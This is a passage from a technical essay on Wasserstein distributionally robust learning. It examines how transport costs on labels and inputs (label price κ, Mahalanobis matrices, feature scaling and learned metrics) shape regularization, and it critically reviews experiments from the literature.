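This can lead to very different models. Suppose the true relation is linear with weights w, and the noise has the same distribution at every input. Then the true model's expected absolute error is the same at every x, so no covariate shift can raise it. The feature-only cost still adds a penalty of ρ‖w‖$_*$, which pulls the fitted weights away from the truth. Covariate shift is dangerous mainly when the model is wrong in some regions of the input space, because moving people into those regions raises the average loss.

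The conditional risk depends on P(y | x), which the bank doesn't know. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) faces the same problem, although it considers shifts that reweight the inputs rather than transport them. It treats the worst case over the conditional risk as the gold standard but notes that computing it requires many labels for the same input, so it works with upper bounds instead.

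The same paper illustrates the difference with a one-dimensional regression. An adversary that reweights inputs and labels jointly picks cases with high individual losses, which in this example are mostly noisy cases with x > 0, whereas one that can reweight only the inputs picks the cases with x < 0, where the conditional risk is high. Joint reweighting overestimates the loss under covariate shift, and ordinary training badly underestimates it.

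Wang, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift*, estimate the conditional distribution directly. Their decision-maker sees one new input x, possibly far from the historical data, and needs a decision that does well on the unknown label Y. They build two estimates of the distribution of Y at x, put a Wasserstein ball around each, and use the intersection as the ambiguity set, which may be empty if the radii are too small. One estimate averages the labels of nearby cases, which works well where data are dense but becomes unstable elsewhere. The other comes from a parametric model such as linear regression, which extrapolates more steadily but may have the wrong form. They argue that sets built without this structure can be too conservative when only the inputs shift.

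### Regression: a cheap label removes the shrinkage

With the separable cost, the adversary has two ways to change the error $w^\top x - y$. One unit of budget spent on the inputs changes it by up to ‖w‖$_*$, while one unit spent on the label changes it by 1/κ. Splitting the budget gives a weighted average of the two rates, so the adversary does best to use the larger one. For a convex loss with Lipschitz constant G and unbounded data, the worst-case loss is

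$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(w^\top x_i-y_i)+\rho\,G\,\max\{\|w\|_*,\,1/\kappa\}.$$

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove more generally that, for any norm on inputs and labels together, the penalty is the dual norm of the vector (w, −1). For the separable cost, this dual norm is the maximum above. The same replacement works in the order-2 formula for squared loss, because its derivation depends only on the largest change in error per unit of distance.

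As long as ‖w‖$_*$ is below 1/κ, the penalty is constant and doesn't shrink the weights. The adversary spends the whole budget on changing labels, and no choice of w protects against this because every linear model's error changes one for one with the label. If the unpenalized fit has a norm below 1/κ, it is also the robust fit. A smaller κ increases the worst-case loss but regularizes the model less.

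For example, take two cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a single weight, a Huber loss with threshold 1, and ρ = 0.3. Ordinary training gives a weight of 1, and robust training with frozen labels gives 0.7. If labels can change, the robust weight is still 0.7 at κ = 2, but it rises to 0.8 at κ = 1.25 and 1 at κ = 1. In effect, the penalty can't push the weight below 1/κ.

A joint Euclidean cost avoids the abrupt change. It measures the combined move as $\sqrt{\|x-x'\|_2^2+\kappa^2(y-y')^2}$, and the penalty factor becomes

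$$\sqrt{\|w\|_2^2+1/\kappa^2}.$$

The adversary now moves inputs and labels together. For large weights, the penalty is almost the ordinary norm penalty. For weights near zero, the factor is approximately a constant plus κ‖w‖₂²/2, so the pull toward zero shrinks in proportion to the weights, as it does with a squared norm penalty. In the two-case example with κ = 1, the fitted weight is about 0.81.

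Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use the joint Euclidean cost for regression with kernels. Wu and colleagues also treat the output as a movable coordinate in regression, but they assign label changes an infinite cost in classification.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues describe the schemes with finite κ as more intuitively appealing. For regression, this seems doubtful when the purpose is to limit overfitting, because a small κ can remove the regularization entirely. Some regularization remains with a joint norm, or with a κ large enough that 1/κ is well below the norm of any plausible model.

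### Classification: flips far from the boundary

In classification, a finite κ usually has the opposite effect. Write $m_i = y_i\,w^\top x_i$ for the score of case i. For logistic regression, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues reduce the robust problem to a convex program:

$$\min_{w,\lambda,s}\ \lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{aligned} &\log(1+e^{-m_i})\le s_i,\\ &\log(1+e^{m_i})-\kappa\lambda\le s_i,\\ &\|w\|_*\le\lambda. \end{aligned}$$

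The first constraint covers a case that keeps its label, and the second covers a case whose label flips. Flipping the label turns the score from $m_i$ into $-m_i$ and raises the logistic loss by exactly $m_i$, because $\log(1+e^{m})-\log(1+e^{-m})=m$. At the optimum, $s_i$ is therefore the ordinary loss plus max(0, $m_i$ − κλ). For a fixed w, the robust problem adds to the training loss

$$\min_{\lambda\ge\|w\|_*}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\;m_i-\kappa\lambda)\Big\}.$$

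If no score exceeds κ‖w‖$_*$, the second part vanishes at λ = ‖w‖$_*$ and the ordinary penalty ρ‖w‖$_*$ remains. A correctly classified case with score $m_i$ lies at a distance of $m_i/\|w\|_*$ from the decision boundary. So flipping a case's label can raise the loss more than moving inputs at the same transport cost only if the case is on the correct side and farther than κ from the boundary.

Suppose ‖w‖$_*$ = 2 and ρ = 0.1. Nine of ten cases have a score of 1 and lie half a unit from the boundary. The tenth has a score of 6 and lies 3 units away. With κ = 1, flipping the tenth label changes a tenth of the mass, uses up the budget of 0.1, and raises the average loss by 6/10 = 0.6. With frozen labels, the added term is only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

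| κ | Added term | What the adversary does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | Flips the distant case and a third of the mass of the others |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | Flips the distant case and spends the other half of the budget on inputs |
| 1 | 0.6 | Flips the distant case, which uses the whole budget |
| 2 | 0.3 | Flips half the mass of the distant case |
| 3 or more | 0.2 | Gains nothing from flips and moves only inputs |

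Doubling all the weights doubles every score and each entry in the middle column, so at κ = 1 the pull toward smaller weights is three times as strong as with frozen labels. The pull also depends on the data, because the formula penalizes a model for being very confident that a particular applicant is safe, which a norm of w alone can't do. The 2015 paper describes the second part of the formula as a complementary regularization term and interprets κ as the modeler's trust in the labels.

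The hinge loss behaves similarly, but flipping a label becomes worthwhile a little closer to the boundary. A case whose score $m_i$ is above 1 has zero loss, and flipping its label raises the loss to 1 + $m_i$.

When κ ≤ 2ρ, the model learns nothing. The adversary can flip the label on half the mass of every case, making both labels equally likely. Because the logistic and hinge losses are convex, no model can then have a lower expected loss than w = 0. The loss of w = 0 is the same whatever the labels are, so w = 0 minimizes the worst-case loss.

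### Experiments that varied the label price

In 2015, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared ordinary logistic regression, the regularized version with frozen labels, and the robust version with κ = 1. They used three small datasets (Ionosphere, Thoracic Surgery and Breast Cancer) and three pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. They averaged each result over 100 random training samples. For the small datasets, they trained on 60% of the data and tested on the rest, and for the digits, they trained on 1,000 images and tested on the full test set.

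Allowing label changes at a finite transport cost gave the highest accuracy on all six problems, 0.3 to 1 percentage point above frozen labels. Accuracy rose from 86.1% to 87.0% on Ionosphere and from 95.7% to 96.7% on fives against sixes. The average of the largest log losses improved more, falling from 0.67 to 0.38 on ones against sevens. This is expected from a term that penalizes overconfidence, because very large log losses come from confident mistakes.

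In the first experiment of their 2019 paper, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues tried κ = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and infinity, measuring input distance by the largest change in any pixel. They trained linear support vector machines on 500 images from three pairs of similar digits and tested them on about 12,000 others, again with 100 repetitions. The value 0.25 gave the best accuracy at every radius, and accuracy fell noticeably on either side. If pixel intensities run from 0 to 1, this value gives a label flip the same transport cost as changing every pixel by a quarter of its range. Accuracy also stayed near its peak over a wider range of radii than with frozen labels, which makes the radius easier to tune. The 2015 paper reports the same advantage on Ionosphere.

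These charts compare settings by their results on test images, which aren't available when choosing κ in practice. The next experiments therefore used five-fold cross-validation to choose κ and the radius, holding out each fifth of the training data in turn to evaluate every setting. With polynomial kernels, accuracy rose from 95.2% to 97.0% for distinguishing threes from eights and from 95.0% to 96.5% for fours from nines. With the other two kernels, it rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

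Another test covered ten standard datasets with three input norms each. It scored the models by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the reported averages, the model with a tuned, finite label cost κ did better in 24 of the 30 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in five. These results are more mixed than the paper's description of a finite label cost as consistently better across all datasets. Three of the gains exceeded one point, with the largest 3.1 points on Thoracic Surgery, and no loss exceeded half a point.

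An experiment on recognizing 20 categories of object in photographs showed a similar pattern. Tuning κ raised the mean average precision, a summary of how well the classifiers rank images, from 69.92 to 70.69. But scores rose for only 11 categories, fell for five and were unchanged for four, and nearly all of the average gain came from four of the 11 that rose.

The results support using a finite κ as an additional regularizer for classification, but they are rather weak evidence for the reason usually given for it. The test data came from the same datasets as the training data, and nobody corrupted the labels or changed the relation between inputs and labels. The tuned models also had one more setting to adjust than the models they were compared with. All the experiments are on classification, so they don't address the loss of shrinkage in regression.

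### When to freeze the labels

Freezing the labels makes sense when they are reliable and the problems will be in the inputs. For example, a bank usually knows whether a past borrower repaid. With frozen labels, the penalties are simple norms that standard software can handle, and there is no κ to tune. *Robustness Measures* likewise recommends infinite κ to a decision-maker who is not concerned with mislabeling.

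The case for a finite κ is strongest when people label the data by judgment and make mistakes, or when the relation between inputs and labels may change. For example, if a recession raises default rates at every income level, a set that allows only features to shift doesn't include the resulting population.

Even so, the adversary's flips don't look much like a recession. In the ten-case example, the adversary flips the label of the applicant who looks safest, while a recession would probably do most harm to borderline applicants. Random labeling errors would not single out the safest applicant either. One remedy is to let κ vary between cases, which the dual formula allows. The adversary then gains from flipping case i when $m_i$ exceeds $\kappa_i\lambda$. The bank could set a low $\kappa_i$ for turning a borderline repayer into a defaulter, and a high or infinite $\kappa_i$ for changes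 it considers impossible.

*Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) estimates each case's true label and allows for errors in the estimate. Its worst-case loss also equals the ordinary loss plus a term that discourages excessive certainty. The choice of loss function can also reduce the effect of wrong labels. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) reports that its robust classifiers were remarkably resilient when some training labels were flipped. Its analysis involves an average in which only cases with scores between 0 and 1 count, so a wrong label far from the boundary has little effect on the fit. A user worried about mislabeled training data may therefore benefit more from a bounded loss than from a finite κ.

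The ratio ρ/κ can guide the choice of a finite κ, because no distribution in the set changes more than that share of the labels. With ρ = 0.1, a limit of 2% wrong labels means κ = 5. But inputs and labels share one budget, and at κ = 5 flipping a label raises the loss more than spending the same budget on moving inputs only for cases more than 5 units from the boundary. If the data contain no such cases, the fitted model is the same as with frozen labels.

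Separate limits on inputs and labels avoid this problem. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning* (2019) uses a separable cost with κ = 1, but it also fixes the input distribution, which unlabeled cases help determine, and bounds the label probabilities. In one setting, the bounds are a 95% confidence interval calculated from the labeled sample. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how labels are matched to inputs, which is closer to what a lender fears in a recession.

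## What changes when some directions cost less than others?

Besides pricing label changes with κ, a modeler can price the inputs relative to each other, as in the earlier example of the bank that expects incomes to drift more than debts. The usual tool for this is the Mahalanobis cost, which measures the length of a move Δ as

$$\|\Delta\|_\Lambda = \sqrt{\Delta^\top \Lambda\, \Delta}.$$

Here Λ is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The order-1 cost is this length, and the order-2 cost is its square. We again assume that labels can't change.

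With two inputs, the moves of length at most one fill an ellipse. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of Λ, and it extends $1/\sqrt{v}$ from the center along an eigenvector with eigenvalue v. If Λ is diagonal, the ellipse's axes line up with the input axes. Off-diagonal entries can tilt the ellipse, so that raising income and debt together can have a lower transport cost than raising one and lowering the other. If an eigenvalue were zero, moves along its eigenvector would have zero transport cost.

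In *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) argue that treating all directions equally can make decisions too cautious. If two ambiguity sets contain the true distribution with the same probability, the one that leaves out more of the harmful distributions gives the same guarantee with a smaller worst-case loss.

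### Expensive moves and light penalties

To find the penalty, we need the dual norm of w. Let $\Lambda^{1/2}$ be the symmetric positive definite matrix whose square is Λ. For any move Δ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$w^\top\Delta = (\Lambda^{-1/2}w)^\top(\Lambda^{1/2}\Delta) \;\le\; \|\Lambda^{-1/2}w\|_2\,\|\Lambda^{1/2}\Delta\|_2 \;=\; \sqrt{w^\top\Lambda^{-1}w}\;\|\Delta\|_\Lambda .$$

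The two sides are equal when Δ is a positive multiple of $\Lambda^{-1}w$. The dual norm is therefore $\|w\|_{\Lambda^{-1}} = \sqrt{w^\top\Lambda^{-1}w}$, which uses the inverse of the matrix that defines the transport cost. *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2017) states this as a lemma, although its printed proof uses Λ where it needs $\Lambda^{1/2}$.

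When Λ is diagonal, the dual norm is $\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2/\Lambda_{jj}}$, so it penalizes weights more heavily in directions with a lower transport cost. The table shows this for w = (3, 1), with income as the first input and debt as the second. The middle columns give the maximum distance that all the data can move together along one input when ρ = 0.5.

| Λ | Furthest shift in income | Furthest shift in debt | Most damaging move of length 1 | Dual norm of w |
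|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.50 | 0.50 | (0.95, 0.32) | 3.16 |
| diag(9, 1) | 0.17 | 0.50 | (0.24, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| diag(1, 9) | 0.50 | 0.17 | (0.99, 0.04) | 3.02 |

Making income expensive cuts the penalty by more than half, because the model relies mainly on income. Making debt equally expensive barely changes it.

Both unequal matrices give a lower penalty than the identity, partly because each raises the transport cost in one direction without lowering it in the other. To compare only their shapes, we can divide each matrix by 3, which gives its ellipse the same area as the Euclidean circle. The penalties for diag(3, 1/3) and diag(1/3, 3) are then 2.45 and 5.23, so lowering the transport cost for income now raises the penalty well above the Euclidean value. Multiplying Λ by a constant has the same effect as changing the radius ρ, so if ρ can vary, only the relative transport costs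 matter.

A table in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives a similar rule for other norms. If the length of a move is $\|A\Delta\|_p$, the dual norm is $\|A^{-1}w\|_q$, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With a diagonal A and the largest-coordinate norm (p = ∞), the dual norm is a Lasso penalty with a separate weight on each input.

### The link to adaptive ridge regression

Putting the new dual norm into the order-2 formula for squared loss gives the first part of Theorem 1 of Blanchet, Kang and colleagues:

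$$\min_w \sup_{Q:\,D_c(P_n,Q)\le\rho^2}\sqrt{E_Q\big[(Y-w^\top X)^2\big]} \;=\; \min_w\Big\{\mathrm{RMSE}(w)+\rho\,\|w\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\Big\},$$

where c is the squared Mahalanobis distance with frozen labels. The paper's general formula has a misprinted exponent, which its formula for diagonal matrices corrects.

The theorem connects the transport cost to adaptive ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\sum_j a_j w_j^2$ with a separate weight $a_j$ for each input. For a diagonal Λ, these weights are proportional to $1/\Lambda_{jj}$. The constant of proportionality depends on the fitted model, because ridge regression penalizes the weighted sum of squares and the robust problem penalizes its square root.

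Adaptive ridge regression usually puts a large $a_j$ on inputs that explain little, which shrinks their weights toward zero and corresponds to a low transport cost for those inputs. But an uninformative input isn't necessarily likely to drift. If income is both the best predictor of repayment and the input most likely to change, adaptive ridge gives it a high transport cost, while protection against the drift requires a low one. Anyone who estimates Λ from data therefore has to decide whether it should shrink the weights of uninformative inputs or protect against drift.

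For logistic regression, the second part of the theorem states that the worst-case loss under the squared cost is the training loss plus $\delta\|w\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$. But its proof uses the unsquared distance as the cost, so the formula holds at order 1, with δ as the radius. For the squared cost, the formula can be far too low. Suppose the training data is a single case with a score of 0 and the dual norm of w is 1. With a squared cost and a budget of 0.01, the adversary can move the case 0.1 units and raise the logistic loss by 0.051, while the formula adds only 0.01. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses the unsquared distance in its version of the result, which also covers the hinge loss and lets prior knowledge rule out some moves.

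### Feature scaling as a choice of cost

Choosing the Euclidean cost also determines the relative cost of each direction, because Euclidean length depends on the units. Suppose the bank records income and debt in thousands of dollars and then switches income to dollars. A $1,000 change in income now has a length of 1,000, while the same change in debt still has a length of 1. In the original units, the new cost is a Mahalanobis cost with Λ = diag(1,000,000, 1). The model can make the same predictions with a weight on income that is 1,000 times smaller, so the penalty on that weight almost vanishes. Changing only the unit has produced an ambiguity set that allows hardly any change in income.

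Wu, Ning and Shi (2025) prove in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* that the Wasserstein distance under any Mahalanobis cost equals the ordinary Wasserstein distance after multiplying every data point by $\Lambda^{1/2}$ (written $\Lambda$ in their paper). They also adjust the radius when the matrix changes, so that the set still contains the true distribution with high probability.

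The most common way to remove units is to standardize, which means subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation $s_j$. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect distances, but dividing by $s_j$ sets $\Lambda_{jj} = 1/s_j^2$. A change of one standard deviation then has the same transport cost for every input. This is a reasonable default if the inputs that varied most in the past will also drift the furthest. But incomes can vary widely across a population while their distribution stays the same, and an input that hardly varied in the past can still jump.

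Scaling the inputs differently changes their relative transport costs. Suppose income has a standard deviation of $20,000 and a range of $400,000, because of a few very high earners, while debt has a standard deviation of $10,000 and a range of $50,000. After standardization, a $2,000 change in income has the same length as a $1,000 change in debt. If the bank instead divides each input by its range, an $8,000 change in income has the same length as a $1,000 change in debt. Changing income then has a much lower transport cost relative to changing debt, because those few earners widen the income range.

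Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, show how much the scaling of inputs can change a Lasso fit. They fitted the Lasso to four datasets after either standardizing the inputs or dividing each by its largest absolute value, and chose the penalty strength by cross-validation. On one dataset, triazines, the five largest coefficients under standardization were all zero under the other scaling. On the housing data the differences were smaller, with the largest coefficient changing from 2.8 to 3.1. The paper doesn't discuss transport costs, but the Lasso's link to the largest-coordinate cost means the two scalings also protect against different shifts.

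Binary inputs have no obvious scale. Suppose one flag marks 1% of applicants as former bankrupts and another marks half of them as homeowners. After standardization, changing the bankruptcy flag moves an applicant a distance of 10, and changing the homeowner flag moves them a distance of 2. At order 2 with ρ = 0.5, the set includes shifts that change the bankruptcy flag for at most 0.25% of cases or the homeowner flag for at most 6.25%. If the flags stay as zeros and ones, the limit is 25% for each.

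Larsson and Wallin also find that the share of ones in a binary input affects how strongly the Lasso and ridge regression shrink its coefficient. Dividing the input by its standard deviation removes this effect for ridge regression, and dividing by its variance removes it for the Lasso, but both make the estimates more variable. These arguments are about estimation, so a bank concerned with shifts would also have to consider how often each flag is likely to change.

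### Using the covariance of the data

Standardization ignores correlations between inputs. Setting Λ to the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ takes them into account. The variance of the prediction $w^\top X$ is $w^\top\Sigma w$, so the dual norm becomes

$$\|w\|_{\Sigma}=\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma\, w}=\text{standard deviation of the model's prediction}.$$

This penalty is the same whatever units the inputs have, since changing units doesn't change the predictions.

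The inverse-covariance cost assigns shorter lengths to shifts along directions in which the data already vary more. Suppose standardized income and debt have a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by one unit has a length of 1.05, while raising income and lowering debt by one unit has a length of 3.16. Under the Euclidean cost, both moves have a length of 1.41. The set therefore allows a much larger general rise in incomes and borrowing than a shift that breaks the correlation, such as a credit boom in which people with low incomes take on large debts.

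The penalties follow the same pattern. The dual norm is 1.90 for weights (1, 1) and 0.63 for weights (1, −1). When two inputs are almost identical, a model can put a large weight on their difference with almost no penalty. People often use ridge regression to prevent such weights.

With squared loss, the sample covariance and an unpenalized intercept, the inverse-covariance cost shrinks all the ordinary least-squares weights $\hat w$ by the same factor. Apart from a constant, the mean squared error equals $\|w-\hat w\|_\Sigma^2$. The penalty uses the same norm, so for any size of penalty the best $w$ lies on the line segment between zero and $\hat w$. Unless the weights shrink to zero, the bank therefore ranks applicants exactly as it would without robustness.

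Putting weight on low-variance directions can also leave a model vulnerable to small deliberate changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes adversarial vulnerability in a simple setting to a mismatch between inverse-covariance distance and Euclidean distance. For an attacker limited by Euclidean length, the move (1, −1) is fairly short, but it is long under the inverse-covariance cost, which therefore provides little protection against it.

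Experiments with neural networks are more favorable to the inverse covariance. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) trained networks on perturbed cases, limiting either the Euclidean or the inverse-covariance length of each perturbation. They kept the average Euclidean length roughly equal, so the comparison mostly reflects the shape of the limits. Against an attack that edits malicious PDF files, the detection rate was 87.4% with Euclidean limits and 92.9% with limits based on the covariance of harmless files only. Accuracy on unmodified files was about the same. The covariance-based limits also did better on credit and spam data.

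On the spam data, they also did better against standard attacks that treat all inputs alike, so a close match between training and attack can't be the whole explanation. Still, the results only indirectly support using this cost in Wasserstein robustness. The training method limits the change to each case separately, as an infinite-order ball does, so changing one case less doesn't allow another to change more. The attackers were also trying to make bad cases look harmless, which suits a matrix based on harmless cases, but ordinary drift in a population need not move bad cases in that direction.

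### Prices that depend on the data point

A single matrix sets the same prices for every case. But the bank may check the incomes of salaried applicants against payroll records and have to accept what self-employed applicants report. It would then want changes in income to be cheap for the self-employed and expensive for everyone else. Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, allow this by letting the matrix depend on the starting point:

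$$c(x,x')=(x'-x)^\top A(x)\,(x'-x).$$

Such costs have been suggested for cases where the modeler knows less about some regions of the data, or where measurement errors are more common there. The cost of moving from x to x′ can differ from the cost of moving back, so the cost function need not come from a metric, but the dual formula still holds.

For a linear model, let $q_i = w^\top A(x_i)^{-1}w$. The cheapest way to change the prediction on case i by s costs $s^2/q_i$ and moves the case along $A(x_i)^{-1}w$. With a single matrix, all the cases move along parallel lines, while here each case can have its own direction. For squared loss and errors $r_i$, solving the inner problem of the dual formula gives

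$$\inf_{\lambda>\max_i q_i}\Big\{\lambda\rho^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\lambda\, r_i^2}{\lambda-q_i}\Big\}.$$

(The closed form printed in the paper is incorrect. It omits the budget term and has a plus sign in the denominator.) If every $q_i$ equals the same number q, this reduces to $(\mathrm{RMSE}+\rho\sqrt q)^2$. Otherwise the added loss depends on which cases have the large errors. At a small radius, it is approximately

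$$2\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2\,q_i}\,.$$

For example, suppose a self-employed applicant has q = 4, a salaried applicant has q = 1, and ρ = 0.1. A model with an error of 3 on the self-employed applicant and 1 on the salaried one has an added loss of about 0.86. A second model with the same values of q but the errors swapped has an added loss of about 0.51. Both models have the same training loss, so a single matrix that gave them equal dual norms would also give them equal worst-case losses. Under the point-dependent cost, the model that is more accurate where the data are less reliable has the lower worst-case loss.

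Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang tested a varying transport cost on portfolios of 20 stocks from the S&P 500, rebalanced monthly from 2000 to 2017, and repeated the test for 100 random choices of stocks. They assigned a lower transport cost to changes in a past month's returns if the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply, was high in that month. Across the settings they tried, these portfolios offered a better combination of average return and risk than portfolios based on the Euclidean cost. However, each month's cost matrix was a multiple of the identity, so the cost varied between months but not between stocks. The test therefore supports varying the cost between observations, but it provides no evidence on whether the cost should also depend on direction.

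## Can the cost be learned, and from what?

The matrices so far came from the units, the spread of the data or the modeler's judgment. Several methods instead fit Λ to a signal such as the training labels, the loss from the final decision, differences between several datasets, or records of how individual cases changed over time. A single dataset can show which inputs matter for prediction, but it contains no example of the population changing.

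### Labels in one dataset

Blanchet and colleagues take their approach from metric learning, which fits a distance function so that similar items end up close together. They make two lists of pairs of training cases. List M contains near neighbors with the same label, which should be close. List N contains pairs with different labels, which should be far apart. They then solve

$$\min_{\Lambda}\ \sum_{(i,j)\in M}\|x_i-x_j\|_\Lambda^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{(i,j)\in N}\|x_i-x_j\|_\Lambda^2\ \ge 1,$$

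where Λ may have no negative eigenvalues. The number 1 only sets the overall scale, which the radius can offset. The squared Mahalanobis distance then becomes the transport cost, with labels frozen, and five-fold cross-validation chooses the radius.

Suppose the bank uses standardized income and debt and considers only diagonal matrices. Over the pairs in M, the squared differences add up to 2 for each input. List N has two pairs, one that differs by 3 in income only and one that differs by 1 in debt only. The bank then minimizes $2\Lambda_{11}+2\Lambda_{22}$ subject to $9\Lambda_{11}+\Lambda_{22}\ge1$. Increasing $\Lambda_{11}$ contributes nine times as much to the constraint as increasing $\Lambda_{22}$ by the same amount, so the solution is $\Lambda_{11}=1/9$ and $\Lambda_{22}=0$, which gives changes in debt a transport cost of zero.

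This problem extends beyond the example. The objective and the constraint are both linear in Λ, so whenever a minimum exists, there is a solution that assigns a positive transport cost to movement along one direction and zero cost to movement perpendicular to it. With that solution, a linear classifier with logistic loss has an infinite worst-case loss unless it gives the zero-cost directions no weight. The metric learning step would therefore fix the direction of the weights, and robust training could only choose their scale. The penalty formula with $\Lambda^{-1}$ also fails, because Λ has no inverse.

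Using plain distances instead of squared ones in the constraint helps. In the example, the constraint becomes $3\sqrt{\Lambda_{11}}+\sqrt{\Lambda_{22}}\ge1$, with solution $\Lambda_{11}=0.09$ and $\Lambda_{22}=0.01$. The original 2002 method by Eric Xing and co-authors, which Blanchet and colleagues cite, uses plain distances. The experiments may therefore have avoided the problem if they followed that method's algorithm.

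A change in income is now three times as long as an equal change in debt. A radius that lets everyone's debt shift by 0.6 standard deviations lets everyone's income shift by only 0.2. Blanchet and colleagues intend this effect. In their illustration, the label depends only on the first of two inputs, and metric learning gives changes in that input a high transport cost. They argue that the adversary then has to weigh that cost against the damage the change does.

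The informative input therefore gets the lighter penalty, as in adaptive ridge regression, and the model has little protection if that input drifts. The bank can't foresee such a drift from the labels, because they only show how income and repayment were related in the past.

### How well the learned cost predicts

Blanchet and colleagues tested the method on six standard classification datasets, using 200 random splits of each. They compared it with logistic regression, with and without a Lasso penalty. The table shows the average results for the Lasso and the learned cost. Lower log loss is better.

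| Dataset | Training cases | Log loss, Lasso | Log loss, learned cost | Accuracy, Lasso | Accuracy, learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 40 | 0.428 | 0.126 | 92.9% | 95.4% |
| BN | 20 | 0.340 | 0.275 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| QSAR biodegradation | 80 | 0.755 | 0.557 | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| MAGIC telescope | 30 | 0.610 | 0.571 | 66.5% | 72.7% |
| MiniBooNE | 30 | 0.910 | 0.613 | 71.7% | 71.4% |
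| Spambase | 150 | 0.588 | 0.333 | 81.1% | 88.7% |

The learned cost gives lower log loss on all six datasets. It gives higher accuracy on four but slightly lower accuracy on BN and MiniBooNE, so the improvement in log loss on those two comes from better-calibrated probabilities or fewer confident mistakes.

The Lasso results are suspiciously poor. On two datasets, the Lasso had a log loss above 0.693, the loss of a model that gives every case a 50% probability, so a penalty strong enough to remove every input would have done better. Ordinary logistic regression did far worse, with an average log loss of 35.5 on the QSAR data, which shows how badly unpenalized models can overfit samples of this size.

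The comparison also changes the order of the ball and the norm, not only whether the cost is learned. The Lasso corresponds to an order-1 ball with the largest-coordinate norm, while the learned model uses an order-2 ball with a Mahalanobis norm. The table has no robust model with an unlearned Mahalanobis or Euclidean cost, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from learning Λ. The training and test cases came from the same datasets, and Blanchet and colleagues kept the training sets small so that the sample would differ noticeably from the population. The experiment therefore tests sampling error and provides no evidence about shifts after deployment.

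A second version measures distance after adding quadratic terms to the inputs. The classifier is still linear in the original inputs, and the adversary still moves those inputs, but the transport cost of a move can now depend on where it starts. This version had a lower average log loss than the first on five of the six datasets. The largest improvement was on BN, where the loss fell from 0.275 to 0.194.

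The simple penalty formula doesn't hold for logistic regression with a squared cost, so Blanchet and colleagues solve the dual formula numerically. They replace its maximum over destinations with a smooth average that gives much more weight to destinations with high values. They estimate this average from random points and update the regression weights and λ by gradient steps.

The smooth average never exceeds the true maximum. With d inputs and a small enough smoothing parameter ε, it falls short by at most dε log(1/ε). But the printed algorithm sets ε = 0.5, and with 30 inputs this expression is about 10.4, many times larger than any loss in the table for the robust model. At this setting, the theorem therefore gives little assurance that the solver found the worst case. If it didn't, the fitted model is less robust than its radius suggests.

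### Making the learned cost less noisy

A list of pairs drawn from a few dozen cases can be unreliable. In *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017) also make the metric learning robust. They assume that only a share α of the pairs is reliable, without knowing which, and choose Λ for the worst subset of that size.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. Under the current Λ, it selects the same-label pairs that are farthest apart and the different-label pairs that are closest together, keeping a share α of each list. It then refits Λ to the selected pairs. The paper also treats a version with triplets, in which case i should be closer to case j than to case k. Each triplet adds

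$$\max\{0,\ \|x_i-x_j\|_\Lambda^2-\|x_i-x_k\|_\Lambda^2+1\}$$

to the objective, and the robust version keeps the triplets with the largest values.

This is an odd way to handle bad pairs, because a mislabeled case tends to produce pairs that fit poorly, and the algorithm keeps the pairs that fit worst. With triplets, if at least 10% add zero to the objective under a given Λ, the robust objective at α = 90% equals the ordinary one, because the discarded triplets all add zero.

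The experiments use the same six datasets. With pairs and α = 90%, the average log loss falls on five datasets and is unchanged on breast cancer, but no improvement exceeds 0.016. The clearer benefit is that the log loss varies less between splits. Its standard deviation falls on all six datasets, for example from 0.034 to 0.023 on breast cancer.

With α = 50%, the results vary even less, but the average log loss is higher on every dataset than without the second layer. Blanchet and colleagues describe this as shrinking toward the Lasso model. The shift is slight. On the breast cancer dataset, for example, the loss rises from 0.126 to 0.132, compared with 0.428 for the Lasso.

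### The loss from the decision

Metric learning chooses Λ before robust training begins, so the matrix doesn't depend on the loss the user wants to reduce. Ohnemus and colleagues connect the two steps. For each Λ, let $\mathcal U_\Lambda$ be the ambiguity set and $w^*(\Lambda)$ the robust decision. They then look for

$$\min_\Lambda\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal U_\Lambda}E_Q\big[\ell(w^*(\Lambda);Z)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr(P\in\mathcal U_\Lambda)\ge1-\beta.$$

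P is the true distribution, and β is the acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. The problem is bilevel because each choice of Λ in the outer problem requires solving an inner robust optimization problem.

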